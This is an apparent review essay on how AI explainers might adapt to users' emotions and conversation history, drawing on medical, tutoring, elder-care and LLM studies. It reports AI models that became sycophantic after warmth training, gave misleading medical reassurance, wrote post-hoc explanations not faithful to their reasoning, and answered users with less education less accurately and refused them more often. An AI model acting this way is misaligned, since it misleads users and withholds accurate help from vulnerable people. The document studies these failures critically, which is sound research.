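Researchers at NIVEL, a Dutch health research institute, tested whether a doctor could counter the effect of bad news. They showed 50 healthy women a video of a scripted consultation in which a patient learns that her cancer is incurable, and asked them to imagine themselves in her place. A randomly chosen half saw a version with a few supportive remarks from the doctor, such as "No matter what happens, we won't ever abandon you." The remarks added 38 seconds, according to NIVEL's *During bad news consultation, patients remember more when doctor is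 empathic*.

Two papers report the results, but they describe the same 50 women, so they are not independent evidence. *The power of clinicians' affective communication* (Sep, van Osch and colleagues, 2014) measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. It rose in all the women when they heard the diagnosis, then fell further in those who heard the supportive remarks, who also remembered more. *Reducing patients' anxiety and uncertainty, and improving recall in bad news consultations* (van Osch, Sep and colleagues, 2014) found that the remarks reduced anxiety (*p* = .01) and uncertainty (*p* = .04) and improved recall (*p* = .05), especially of the prognosis. The result for recall is on the usual borderline of significance, a 5% chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the remarks had no effect.

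Van Osch and colleagues could not confirm that the women remembered more because the remarks calmed them. Later studies varied the design. Medendorp, Visser and colleagues (2017), in *How oncologists' communication improves (analogue) patients' recall of information*, had the doctor speak in a way meant to convey trustworthiness. Danzi, Perlini and colleagues (2018), in *Affective communication during bad news consultation*, added four supportive comments. Visser, Tollenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Does silence speak louder than words?*, compared a standard consultation with two in which the doctor responded to the patient's emotion, one with supportive speech and the other with attentive silence. Westendorp, Stouthard and colleagues (2021), in *The power of clinician-expressed empathy to increase information recall*, recorded real consultations with women who had incurable breast cancer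 and rated each oncologist's empathy from 0 to 100.

| Study | Listeners | Effect on memory | Did lower stress explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Osch and colleagues | 50 healthy women | Better recall, on the borderline of significance | Not confirmed |
| Medendorp and colleagues | People imagining themselves as the patient | Better recall | No, judging by heart rate |
| Danzi and colleagues | 54 healthy women | No difference | Stress seemed lower, but recall was the same |
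| Visser and colleagues | 217 people imagining themselves as the patient | Better at picking the right answer from a list, no better at recalling it unprompted | No |
| Westendorp and colleagues | 41 patients | Better recall after more empathic consultations | No |

Patients in the real consultations remembered 77% of what they heard about treatment options but only 40% of what they heard about side effects. The study could not show that empathy caused better recall, since an oncologist may find it easier to be warm towards a patient who is following well.

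Visser, Tollenaar and colleagues (2017), in *Are psychophysiological arousal and self-reported emotional stress during an oncological consultation related*, tested more directly whether stress impairs memory. They fitted 181 students with sensors, showed them a video of a bad-news consultation and telephoned a day later with an unexpected memory test. The video raised the students' stress. They then compared 24 bodily and eight self-reported measures with two measures of memory, making 64 comparisons. About three of these would look significant by chance alone, but only one did, with a weak correlation of 0.19. Watching a video is milder than hearing one's own diagnosis, so extreme fear may still impair memory, but nobody in this line of research has shown that it does.

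Supportive communication therefore probably improves memory a little, for some reason other than calming people. *The value of physicians' affect-oriented communication for patients' recall of information* (Visser, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2017), a review of six experiments, supports much the same conclusion. In the 2019 experiment, silence helped at least as much as supportive speech, and both made up for the disadvantage of participants who had trouble reading and understanding health information. Both also put a gap between the bad news and whatever came next. If the gap is what helps, a chat system could provide one by splitting up its message, without expressing any sympathy.

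### A tutor that responded to emotion

People with less background knowledge also gained the most from an early attempt to build emotional sensitivity into software. D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010), in *A Time for Emoting*, made a version of AutoTutor, the conversational tutoring program, that tried to detect boredom, confusion and frustration from the dialogue, a camera that tracked the student's face and sensors that recorded posture. A set of rules then chose a response based on the program's best guess about the student's emotion and how well the student was doing. The tutor, an animated character, gave an encouraging remark with a matching expression and tone of voice. It attributed the difficulty to the material or to itself, not to the student. For example, it might tell a frustrated student that the topic was hard.

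D'Mello and colleagues randomly assigned 84 students to a supportive version of the tutor or the ordinary one for two sessions on computer literacy. Students who knew little beforehand learned more from the supportive version, but only in the second session. Those who knew more learned less from it than from the ordinary tutor. D'Mello and colleagues concluded that a tutor should hold back support until a student shows a need for it.

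The ordinary version neither detected emotions nor offered this kind of encouragement, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Encouragement at fixed points might have helped the weaker students just as much. A chat assistant would also have only one of the three sources of evidence, the student's words.

### What upset people want explained

It is harder to test whether emotion changes what people need explained, and the main evidence is what people say they want. For *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78. All but one took part as couples in which one partner had mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory or thinking. Participants looked at storyboards in which a household robot, Rosey, either gave a routine reminder, such as to stretch, or raised an alarm, such as for smoke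 in the kitchen. The person in the story asked why, and the robot explained its behaviour in one of four ways. For the smoke alarm, it mentioned an earlier conversation about forgetting to turn off the stove, cited the smoke detector and the temperature, pointed out that the person had left food cooking, or said only that it was about 95% confident.

The explanation based on past conversations received the largest share of the positive ratings for reminders, and the one based on sensors did for alarms. The confidence score did worst in both. In the interviews, participants wanted the robot to be warm about everyday matters and blunt in an emergency. One man said he would be angry if it were "too sweet to me when my kitchen may be on fire". Mood also mattered to another man, who said he would want comfort rather than "a checklist" at the end of a bad day, but would want the robot to get to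 the point on a good day.

These preferences can conflict, because people are most likely to be frightened in an emergency, when they also want the robot to be blunt. The conflict eases once we ask what a frightened person wants to know. One woman imagined an alert that her husband might have fallen. That alone would only make her worry more, but if the robot added that it had heard a thud and then no movement for five minutes, she would know to drop everything. Another woman wanted to hear how bad things were and what would happen if she did not act at once. Both wanted to know how serious the problem was and how quickly they had to act, rather than to hear softer words. Margaret's app left out the same information.

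Gentleness can also hurt. One participant's husband had forgotten to turn off the stove, which had damaged his sense of himself. She thought that repeated, very polite warnings might make him feel worse by treating him as fragile.

Mathur and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and its evidence for this claim is modest. Participants, usually with their partner beside them, imagined their emotions in scenarios they had picked. Nobody measured whether a frightened person would understand more or do more after the explanation they said they preferred.

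### Trust and willingness to continue

The evidence that acknowledging emotion builds trust is more direct, at least between people. In the experiment by Danzi and colleagues, the women who heard supportive comments judged the doctor more empathic and supportive but remembered no more than the others. HealthDay's *Doctor communication style key during bad news encounters* describes another video experiment, in which people who watched an empathic oncologist disclose a cancer diagnosis reported less anxiety and more trust than those who watched a less empathic one.

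The viewers could not ask a question or walk out, so we can't learn from these experiments whether they would have been willing to continue. There is a hint in the storyboard study, where older adults felt that an explanation with no chance of a follow-up shut the conversation down, and took a robot's readiness to stay in the conversation as a sign that they could trust it. Both reactions concern the chance to reply, which a system can give without mentioning feelings. Sharmin and colleagues found no clear link in tutoring logs between an LLM's encouraging language and what students understood next.

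More trust in an explanation is useful only if it is warranted. Mathur and colleagues warn that friendly or confident wording can hide uncertainty and discourage people from questioning what they hear. The shoppers who felt understood by an assistant that asked about their preferences were less likely to catch its mistakes.

### What chat models did with alarming news

Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, looked at how LLMs handle worrying medical information. They used transcripts from the randomised study in which members of the public acted out medical scenarios, so the explanations were about a subject, the person's symptoms. They selected 12 of the longest conversations, covering two scenarios and three models. For each model and scenario, they included one conversation after which the participant chose the right next step and one after which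 the participant did not. Two experts rated the conversations without knowing which was which. They adapted a scheme for judging how applicants to medical school talk to patients, and gave a plus, a zero or a minus on four qualities:

- Sensitivity is building a bond with the patient, for example by showing empathy and making them feel safe.
- Structuring is organising the conversation, getting the essential information and adapting what one says to the patient.
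- Non-intrusiveness is respecting the patient's choices and involving them.
- Non-hostility is keeping one's own negative feelings under control.

The models were nearly always polite, but their sensitivity was uneven. Llama 3 received two pluses and two minuses for sensitivity in its four conversations, and GPT-4o received one plus, two zeros and a minus. Structuring was the main weakness, and neither model earned a plus for it in any conversation.

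In one conversation, a user described abdominal pain so bad that it left them curled up. The model replied that the symptoms were likely to be short-lived. The user added that the pain had gone on for months and that they had vomited twice in the past week. The model then called the vomiting a cause for concern, listed infections, acid reflux and stomach ulcers, and said that doctors might examine the stomach with an endoscope. It did not mention its earlier, more reassuring reply. The user asked twice whether they needed to see someone that day. Both times the model answered that it had no information, and the second time it also named another condition.

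In the other scenario, a 26-year-old new mother said that she was exhausted and out of breath. The model responded that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack and that women are more likely than men to have fatigue beforehand. Those statements are broadly true, but the response didn't include how likely a heart attack was at her age. When she later asked whether her situation was urgent, the model responded with a paragraph about the need for a thorough assessment.

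The models often expressed sympathy in the wrong place. They said they were sorry to hear about the first complaint, then listed frightening possibilities without comment. Sympathy also wasn't enough in one of the most sensitive conversations. The model commiserated over a "tummy ache", asked a question and offered to work out the cause together. It then attributed severe pain after large meals to overeating and suggested smaller portions. The user agreed to try this, and the model recommended a doctor only when asked. The user was probably acting out the same gallstones case that another participant's model had mistaken for indigestion.

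Twelve conversations is a small sample, and the longest ones may be the most troubled. The participants were not ill, the models date from 2024, and the experts judged the text without measuring its effect on anyone. Amelung and colleagues also cite research in which some people were offended when a machine pretended to have emotions. They recommend that developers focus less on apologies and more on collecting and giving the context that puts an alarming statement in proportion. For the young mother, that would have meant asking about chest pain before mentioning heart attacks, then saying how likely one was.

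### The cost of warmth

Many developers have made their models friendlier. The main objection to emotional sensitivity is that making models friendlier also makes them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher raise this objection in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) and in the revised version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

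The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its exact meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They gave the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some tests they added a sentence about the user's feelings, a false belief, or both. The table shows how much higher the warm versions' error rates were than the originals', in percentage points.

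| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task, so an average increase of 7.4 points is large. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The rows come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

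Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent.

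The models are old, and large developers may use more careful training. The researchers point out that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice. But the problem occurs outside the laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it made the model too agreeable.

### Changing the delivery and keeping the facts

Making a model warmer is different from making it sensitive to emotion. A model trained for warmth is warm to everyone, whereas a sensitive one would be brisk with someone whose kitchen is on fire. A system can safely adapt its tone, its pacing and the order in which it says things, but the facts should stay the same. The table applies this to the new mother, who also told the model that she had almost fainted that day.

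| | If she seems calm | If she seems frightened |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Neutral | One sentence acknowledging that nearly fainting is frightening |
| Order | Possible causes, then what to do | How urgent it is, what to do, then possible causes |
| Pacing | One message | Urgency and action first, and the causes once she has replied |
| Facts | Several conditions fit, including anaemia. She should see a doctor promptly. Chest pain would make it an emergency. | The same |

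The doctors in the bad-news videos also changed their manner without changing the facts, giving the same prognosis with and without the supportive remarks. Separating manner from content is harder for a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues had also tried to change only the style of the training replies, but the models' answers to factual questions changed anyway. One possible reason is that, in the human writing that models learn from, warm people often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to sound warm also learns to avoid contradiction.

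A developer therefore has to keep the user's feelings from changing the system's factual claims. One way is to have the system settle the facts before it considers those feelings, then confirm that the final wording still contains the facts. Another is to check for drift with a paired-state test like the sadness experiment. A system passes this test if its factual claims stay the same, whereas a tutor tested with a confused student passes if its explanation changes. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work.

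Order and pacing can also do harm, because the new mother may close the chat after the first message and never see the second. Any fact that would change what she does next, such as the warning about chest pain, therefore belongs in the first message, however upset she is. A frightened user may also need facts that a calm one would not ask for, such as how likely a heart attack is at 26. Adding relevant facts is safe, but omitting one to spare someone's feelings creates the kind of comforting falsehood a sensitive explainer should avoid.

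### Inferring emotion from text

All this assumes that the system can tell how the user feels. People rarely say how they feel, as the recordings of AutoTutor's learners showed, and even a system that guesses well will often be wrong. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages come from distressed users, and that a detector catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 messages from distressed users and 95 from calm ones, so about 70% of the messages it flags will be false positives.

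A system that guesses a user's emotional state should choose adaptations that do little harm if the guess is wrong. Stating first how urgent a problem is suits a calm reader nearly as well as a frightened one. Saying "You sound frightened" is riskier, because a calm reader may find it presumptuous and an upset one may not want to discuss it. A system can also ask how the user feels. One participant in the storyboard study wondered what the robot would do if his watch misread his heart rate. A suggestion from the interview was that the robot could admit the watch might be wrong and then ask, "do you feel okay?"

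Even a correct guess about a user's emotions can feel intrusive, because the user never chose to reveal them. Mathur and colleagues found no outright opposition to using personal data in explanations, but many participants wanted to know who could see it, and one proposed "no-go zones" such as money. Users might reasonably want the same control over guesses about their mood.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not specify how the system makes the inference, but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data obtained by technically processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, from the same month,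 apply this limit to Article 5. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers emotion from a face, a voice, a posture or the way someone types, but not software that infers it from the content of what they write.

The affect-sensitive AutoTutor, with its camera and posture sensors, would therefore probably be illegal in a European school, while a tutor that judged frustration only from a student's words would not. A text tutor that also analysed the student's tone of voice could come under the ban. It is unclear whether the ban covers confusion. The Act lists happiness, sadness, anger and embarrassment as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but it does not mention confusion, which D'Mello and Graesser only tentatively call an emotion. Outside work and education, the Act permits biometric emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk and requires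 whoever uses it to tell the people concerned.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the ban more broadly. If courts accept the Commission's reading, Article 5 would not prohibit an employer's chat assistant from recording that an employee's messages sounded resentful, although data protection law might.

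## Using the history of the interaction

The interaction history consists of the messages exchanged in earlier conversations as well as the current one. A note that an employee sounded resentful is an inference from what they typed, not part of that history. For a single conversation, *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) represents the history at turn *t* as (*q*₁, *r*₁, *q*₂, *r*₂, …, *q*ₜ), where each *q* is what the system received and each *r* is its reply. The history therefore includes the system's own replies, which cause some of the problems described below.

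An explainer can use the history in several ways. Suppose the woman with the $200,000 mortgage comes back a month later to ask whether she should put $5,000 towards the loan. This time she mentions that she also owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% a year.

| Use of the history | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Not repeating what she knows | It skips how the bank works out each month's interest, because she applied that rule correctly last time. |
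| Not repeating what failed | It avoids starting from the split of her first payment, because she drew the wrong rule from those figures. |
| Referring back | It reminds her that the $5,000 would lower next month's interest by $25. |
| Keeping terms and level consistent | It goes on saying "extra payment" and does not switch to "principal prepayment". |
| Admitting a changed assessment | It says that it had presented the extra payment as a good use of the money, but that the card costs her about $83 a month in interest, so she should pay that off first. |

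Systems easily neglect the last of these. In the medical conversations that Amelung and colleagues examined, one model went from reassurance to concern without comment. A user then has to guess whether the new information changed the advice or the model failed to take its earlier advice into account.

### Talk shaped for one listener

Margaret would use her daughter's first name with a neighbour and say "my daughter" to a new doctor. Conversation analysts call it recipient design when speakers shape what they say for a particular listener. A shared past makes this easier, because speakers can refer to something in a word or two when they know the listener remembers it.

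Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured how much talk a shared history saves. One person described 12 abstract figures so that a partner, who could not see them, could put a matching set in the same order. Each pair did this six times. Speakers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. One speaker first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stretched out in front, and eventually called it "the ice skater". Zeng and colleagues later gave GPT-5.2 a version of this task.

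A short name like this relies on both partners remembering it, and an assistant and a user rarely remember a conversation equally well. The assistant can retrieve last month's conversation word for word, while the mortgage holder may have forgotten the $25. "As we worked out last time" would then be worse than no reference, because she would know that she was supposed to remember something. Restating the earlier point in a clause is safer, since it takes a few seconds to read and does no harm if she remembers it.

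### Having the history, reading it and acting on it

Margaret's app had her history but did not use it, while Kimi's tutor detected her repeated mistake but did not change its explanation. To use the history, a system must have access to it, infer something from it and act on the inference, and it can succeed at one step but fail at the next.

An LLM has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it receives, so the software sends it the earlier messages again at every turn. When they no longer fit in the model's context window, the software has to cut them, summarise them or search for the relevant parts, and each of these methods can lose important details. Earlier conversations are available only if the software has stored them.

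LongTutor, a 2026 benchmark for AI tutors, gives a model 199 records of a student's past work in each case. It separately scores how well the model answers questions about those records, diagnoses the student's difficulty and writes a teaching reply. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han et al., 2026) tested five recent models on 1,000 human-annotated cases from the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and an LLM's rating of the teaching reply.

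| Model | Questions about the records | Diagnosis | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4 | 45.5 | 3.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 56.4 | 29.3 | 3.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 37.7 | 3.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2 | 25.8 | 3.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 41.5 | 48.2 | 3.11 |

DeepSeek-V4 Pro was the worst at answering questions about the records but the best at diagnosis. The judge rated GPT-5.6 Sol's teaching highest, although the model misdiagnosed most students.

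Li and colleagues then added software, also called RegulaTutor, that finds the relevant records, has a model interpret them, and turns the interpretation into instructions for the reply. Each claim about the student stays linked to the records that support it, with a note of what those records do not support. Repeated errors on one concept, for example, justify a step-by-step explanation and a quick check, but not the conclusion that the student lacks motivation.

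Across nine comparisons, the software raised accuracy by an average of 13.2 percentage points on the records and 11.6 on diagnosis. But four of those comparisons used versions of the same small model, which gained far more than the rest. The five models in the table gained an average of 3.1 points on the records and 3.4 on diagnosis. With Gemini, accuracy on the records rose by 18.2 points and the teaching score also rose, but accuracy on diagnosis fell by 7.9 points.

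So a tutor can find more of a student's history and earn a better mark for teaching while understanding the student less well. The mark may be at fault, since it came from another LLM and not from any student's learning. But the result is plausible, because students also learn from human tutors who misjudge them. *RegulaTutor* is therefore weak evidence that tutors can do without diagnosis, and fairly good evidence that we shouldn't assume a system has diagnosed a student because it has access to the student's records. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of LLM tutors, sensibly argues that a rich history helps only if the tutor can draw from it a stable estimate to use in later teaching decisions.

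### When the details arrive one at a time

People seldom put everything into their first message, as the medical study showed. In principle, a conversation solves this because they can add the missing details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle details that arrive this way in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and broke each into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. An LLM playing the user first asked only how long it would be until Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then revealed at most one further fact per message. A model that answers when it has only the hourly rate and the target will say three hours. Because of the melting,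 Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours, so a model that sticks to its first answer will be wrong.

Fifteen models did 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The wording of the pieces did not cause the drop, since the models kept 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived as a list in one message. The models had lost little of their ability, since their best attempts at a task were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

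Laban and colleagues trace the problem to four behaviors. The models answered too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They also built on their own wrong attempts, paid too little attention to messages in the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions. In grounding theory's terms, the model treats its guess as common ground although the user never accepted it.

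Repeating the user's earlier messages helped, but not enough. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, with everything repeated in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

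The final repetition works better but is hard to use in practice, because a system cannot predict which message will be the last. Even with it, both models fell well short of their original scores, with the wrong turns still in the conversation.

Newer models also do worse when information comes in pieces, though the drop is smaller. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%, with the biggest improvement in Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok had the highest score when it received everything at once, so a model's performance on complete instructions does not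 show how well it will perform in conversation.

They also tested how much the models' own replies contributed to the loss. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, only about a seventh of the average loss. They rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling other software, but fell by 13 points on programming, where the earlier code was presumably worth keeping.

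Researchers took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of those improvements must be luck, since a conversation chosen because it failed will often do better on a second attempt. But for one model, edited conversations still did better than unedited reruns, by about 8 points. An assistant that could identify and drop its wrong earlier statements would therefore do better than one that kept or discarded everything. Nobody has yet shown how to identify those statements in advance.

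None of these tasks involved explaining anything. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) comes closer because it uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so these declines don't isolate the effect of the conversation the way splitting the instructions does. Either way, patients get worse answers to the later questions, which deal with their particular worries.

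The loss is not always large. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined how personal assistants use earlier evidence as a conversation changes. GPT-5's performance was almost completely stable, while that of several open models deteriorated badly. It may be easier for a model to find evidence in the history than to piece together a request from fragments while ignoring its own mistaken answers.

Training can reduce the drop in performance. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li et al. (2026) rewarded models both for answering correctly and for holding back an answer until they had enough information, and performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. For users, the original study recommends that when a conversation goes wrong, they ask the model to summarise all their requests so far and start a new chat from the summary. This removes the failed attempts, and it also helps with explanations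 because the user can correct any misunderstandings in the summary.

### Drifting away from the right level

An assistant also has to keep to a level once it has found one. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) tested whether an instruction at the start of a conversation is enough. They instructed four small open models to tutor in Spanish at level A1, B1 or C1 of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native speakers. Another copy of the same model played the student and opened every conversation with "Hola". The researchers ran 360 conversations of nine turns each and measured the length and reading difficulty of the tutor's messages.

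The instruction worked at first. Messages for beginners were the shortest and easiest, and those for advanced learners were the longest and hardest. But over the nine turns, messages at all three levels tended to become longer and harder, and the differences between the levels shrank. A real beginner who followed the first message might have been lost by the ninth, without any single message where the tutor became too difficult.

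Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that the simulated student may have influenced the tutor's level, but they did not examine its messages. The student's instructions said only that it was learning Spanish, not at what level, so it may have written fluent Spanish to a tutor that was supposed to be teaching a beginner. A good tutor would respond by raising the level. They still expect similar results with human students, because other work has found that models follow their initial instructions less closely as real conversations go on. The models they tested are also small by current standards, and larger ones may hold a level for longer.

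Drift and adaptation can look identical, but only adaptation changes the level of explanation in response to something the user showed. A system could check which is happening by comparing each draft reply with the user's recent messages and the original instruction, and by asking the user before making a large change.

### Citing the past as a reason

An assistant can cite the history of an interaction as well as use it to shape what it says. For example, it might tell someone that it is reminding them now because they asked it to last week. In the interviews about the household robot Rosey, older adults liked such explanations for everyday reminders, but a larger experiment gives less support for explanations of this kind.

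Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, asked 140 Americans with an average age of 66 to judge a fictional voice assistant called Robin. Each participant went through 16 illustrated scenes with recorded speech, covering eight situations in two versions each. In every scene, Robin gave an older man named Arthur a routine reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. The explanation cited past conversations in one version and current sensor readings in the other. For a reminder about the rubbish, for example, Robin said either that Arthur liked to take it out on Thursdays after breakfast, or that the bin was full and he was moving about in the kitchen. The two versions contained a similar number of facts.

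For routine reminders, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two kinds of explanation. For emergencies, participants preferred the explanations that cited current surroundings on six of the seven measures, with no difference in perceived empathy. Ratings of trust, satisfaction, reliance, likeability and intelligence were 0.25 to 0.39 points higher on five-point scales, and willingness to adopt the assistant was 0.55 points higher on a seven-point scale.

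These differences were modest and depended partly on Robin's manner, which was randomly assigned to be warm, blunt, chatty or reserved for each participant. In emergencies, citing sensors raised trust by about half a point when Robin was reserved and by 0.42 points when it was blunt, but made no detectable difference when it was warm or chatty. A friendly manner may make people less demanding about the evidence behind an alarm, which would be a reason for caution about friendliness.

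An earlier paper by the same team, *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), reports a similar preference for current surroundings among 70 older adults. It appears to describe two of the same four groups, so it does not count as a replication.

The result may reflect how much each kind of explanation can prove. Arthur's past remark that he often forgets the stove makes it a little more likely that he has forgotten it tonight. A sensor reading of a hot burner shows that he has, and he can confirm it by walking into the kitchen. One participant preferred the version that "used verifiable data input". Proof matters less for routine tasks, where Arthur's stated preference for Thursdays is as good a reason to remind him about the bin as the bin being full.

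This limits the case for using history, but only for history cited as evidence. The experiment did not test an assistant that used earlier conversations to choose simpler words or skip what Arthur already knew, because every explanation was a single message in a fixed script. The participants also had no past with Robin. They heard it refer to a fictional man's earlier conversations, so nothing it recalled could have been familiar to them, and familiarity is what made the short names work in the experiment with abstract figures. Finally, the experiment collected participants' ratings but did not measure whether they understood the alert better or would have reached the kitchen sooner.

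### What David cannot tell

The travel assistant in Mathur and Desai's scenario gave David the same kind of explanation, saying that it favoured family-friendly parks over cities because he has a child and likes the outdoors. The reply responded to his question, used his own words and referred back to what he had said, so it did most of what the mortgage holder's assistant did.

The user can scroll up and confirm that he made the remarks the assistant cites, but he cannot confirm that they influenced the recommendation, as a faithful explanation would require. The assistant writes its reason after the recommendation and has access to the whole conversation, so it could easily cite his remarks whether or not they had any effect. Perhaps it would have suggested the same popular park to anyone who asked about a weekend trip. Mathur and Desai add that nobody designed this behaviour, which emerges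 because the model has the earlier messages available, and that nobody has therefore evaluated whether it helps users understand the recommendation.

David had also told the assistant that he was on a budget, but the reply does not mention cost. The park may be cheap, or the assistant may have overlooked his budget. Because the explanation fits the rest of the conversation so well, he is unlikely to notice the omission.

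How much this matters depends on what David wants to do with the answer. If he is deciding whether the park suits his family, a reason constructed afterwards can still be a good one. In Robin's case too, a full bin justifies taking out the rubbish, whatever triggered the reminder. But if the child's grandparents offer to look after her that weekend, David needs to know whether the child made a difference to the recommendation, and he can learn that only from a faithful explanation.

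A more careful assistant would describe how the recommendation fits David's remarks without claiming that they caused it. It could say that the park suits a child and offers plenty to do outdoors, and that it has not checked the prices. David can verify each part of that. A developer who wants the assistant to claim that the remarks influenced the recommendation needs evidence, for instance from deleting one remark and checking whether the recommendation changes. David can do a rough version of this test by asking again in a new chat without mentioning the child.

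### When the history does harm

An inference about a user can become outdated before the system uses it. If the system has stored a note that Kimi forgets to divide every term, it will keep explaining that step after she has learned it. If Margaret's doctor changes her tablets, last month's account of her blood pressure would be misleading. Other inferences are wrong from the start. Margaret's daughter set up the app, and if she typed some of the early messages, the app's record of how Margaret talks about her health is partly based on her daughter's words.

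Storing the evidence along with the inference, as in RegulaTutor, makes such errors easier to find. "Got three equations wrong on 4 May" stays true even if "doesn't understand equations" no longer is. A system can also ask the user whether an old inference still holds, for example, "Last time the fractions were causing trouble. Are they still?" The user can correct it in one short reply, and asking is better than silently skipping or repeating material based on an old guess.

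Using a person's history in an explanation can also reveal it to others. If a voice assistant explains a reminder by saying that Arthur forgot the stove last week, everyone in the room hears it. Explanations that cite current surroundings also raise privacy concerns, because they require sensors in the home, and some participants who valued the sensor readings worried about being monitored. A system can reduce the exposure by storing less. To keep its explanations at the right level, it needs to know that Margaret prefers one point at a time, but it does not need a transcript of the conversation in which it learned that. She should also be able to read, correct and delete what it stores.

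The most serious harm comes from adapting the wrong thing, such as the accuracy of the answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three leading models of the time on questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography of the supposed user before each question. The models tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with little formal education or limited English, and the effect was strongest when it described both. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer these users more often.

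Those models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The mechanism still matters because a long history makes it easier to trigger. The biographies stated each user's education, but a system with months of messages could guess it from spelling and vocabulary. Using that guess to choose shorter sentences might help the user, but using it to choose a less accurate answer, or to leave out a warning that seemed too complicated, would withhold facts from the people least likely to notice.

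A guess about someone's education is also a poor guide to what they need explained. Margaret may have left school at 15 and then kept a firm's accounts for 40 years, in which case she could follow an explanation of mortgage interest better than most graduates. A conversation about the topic gives better evidence because it shows what she already understands.

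## Dialogue compared with a single explanation

A conversation shows an explainer what the user already understands, but it is worth the user's time only if they end up understanding more than they would have from reading one good explanation. Mathur and Desai argue for conversation, but their scenarios cannot show whether it works better. Researchers on tutoring have been testing similar claims since the 1970s, with mixed results.

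It is hard to compare dialogue fairly with a single explanation, because a conversation usually lasts longer than a text takes to read, the explainer may add facts that the text leaves out, and the user may get some practice. In *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) therefore narrowed the claim to what they call the interaction hypothesis, which predicts that people who talk with a tutor, human or computer, will learn more than people who receive a less interactive version of the same content.

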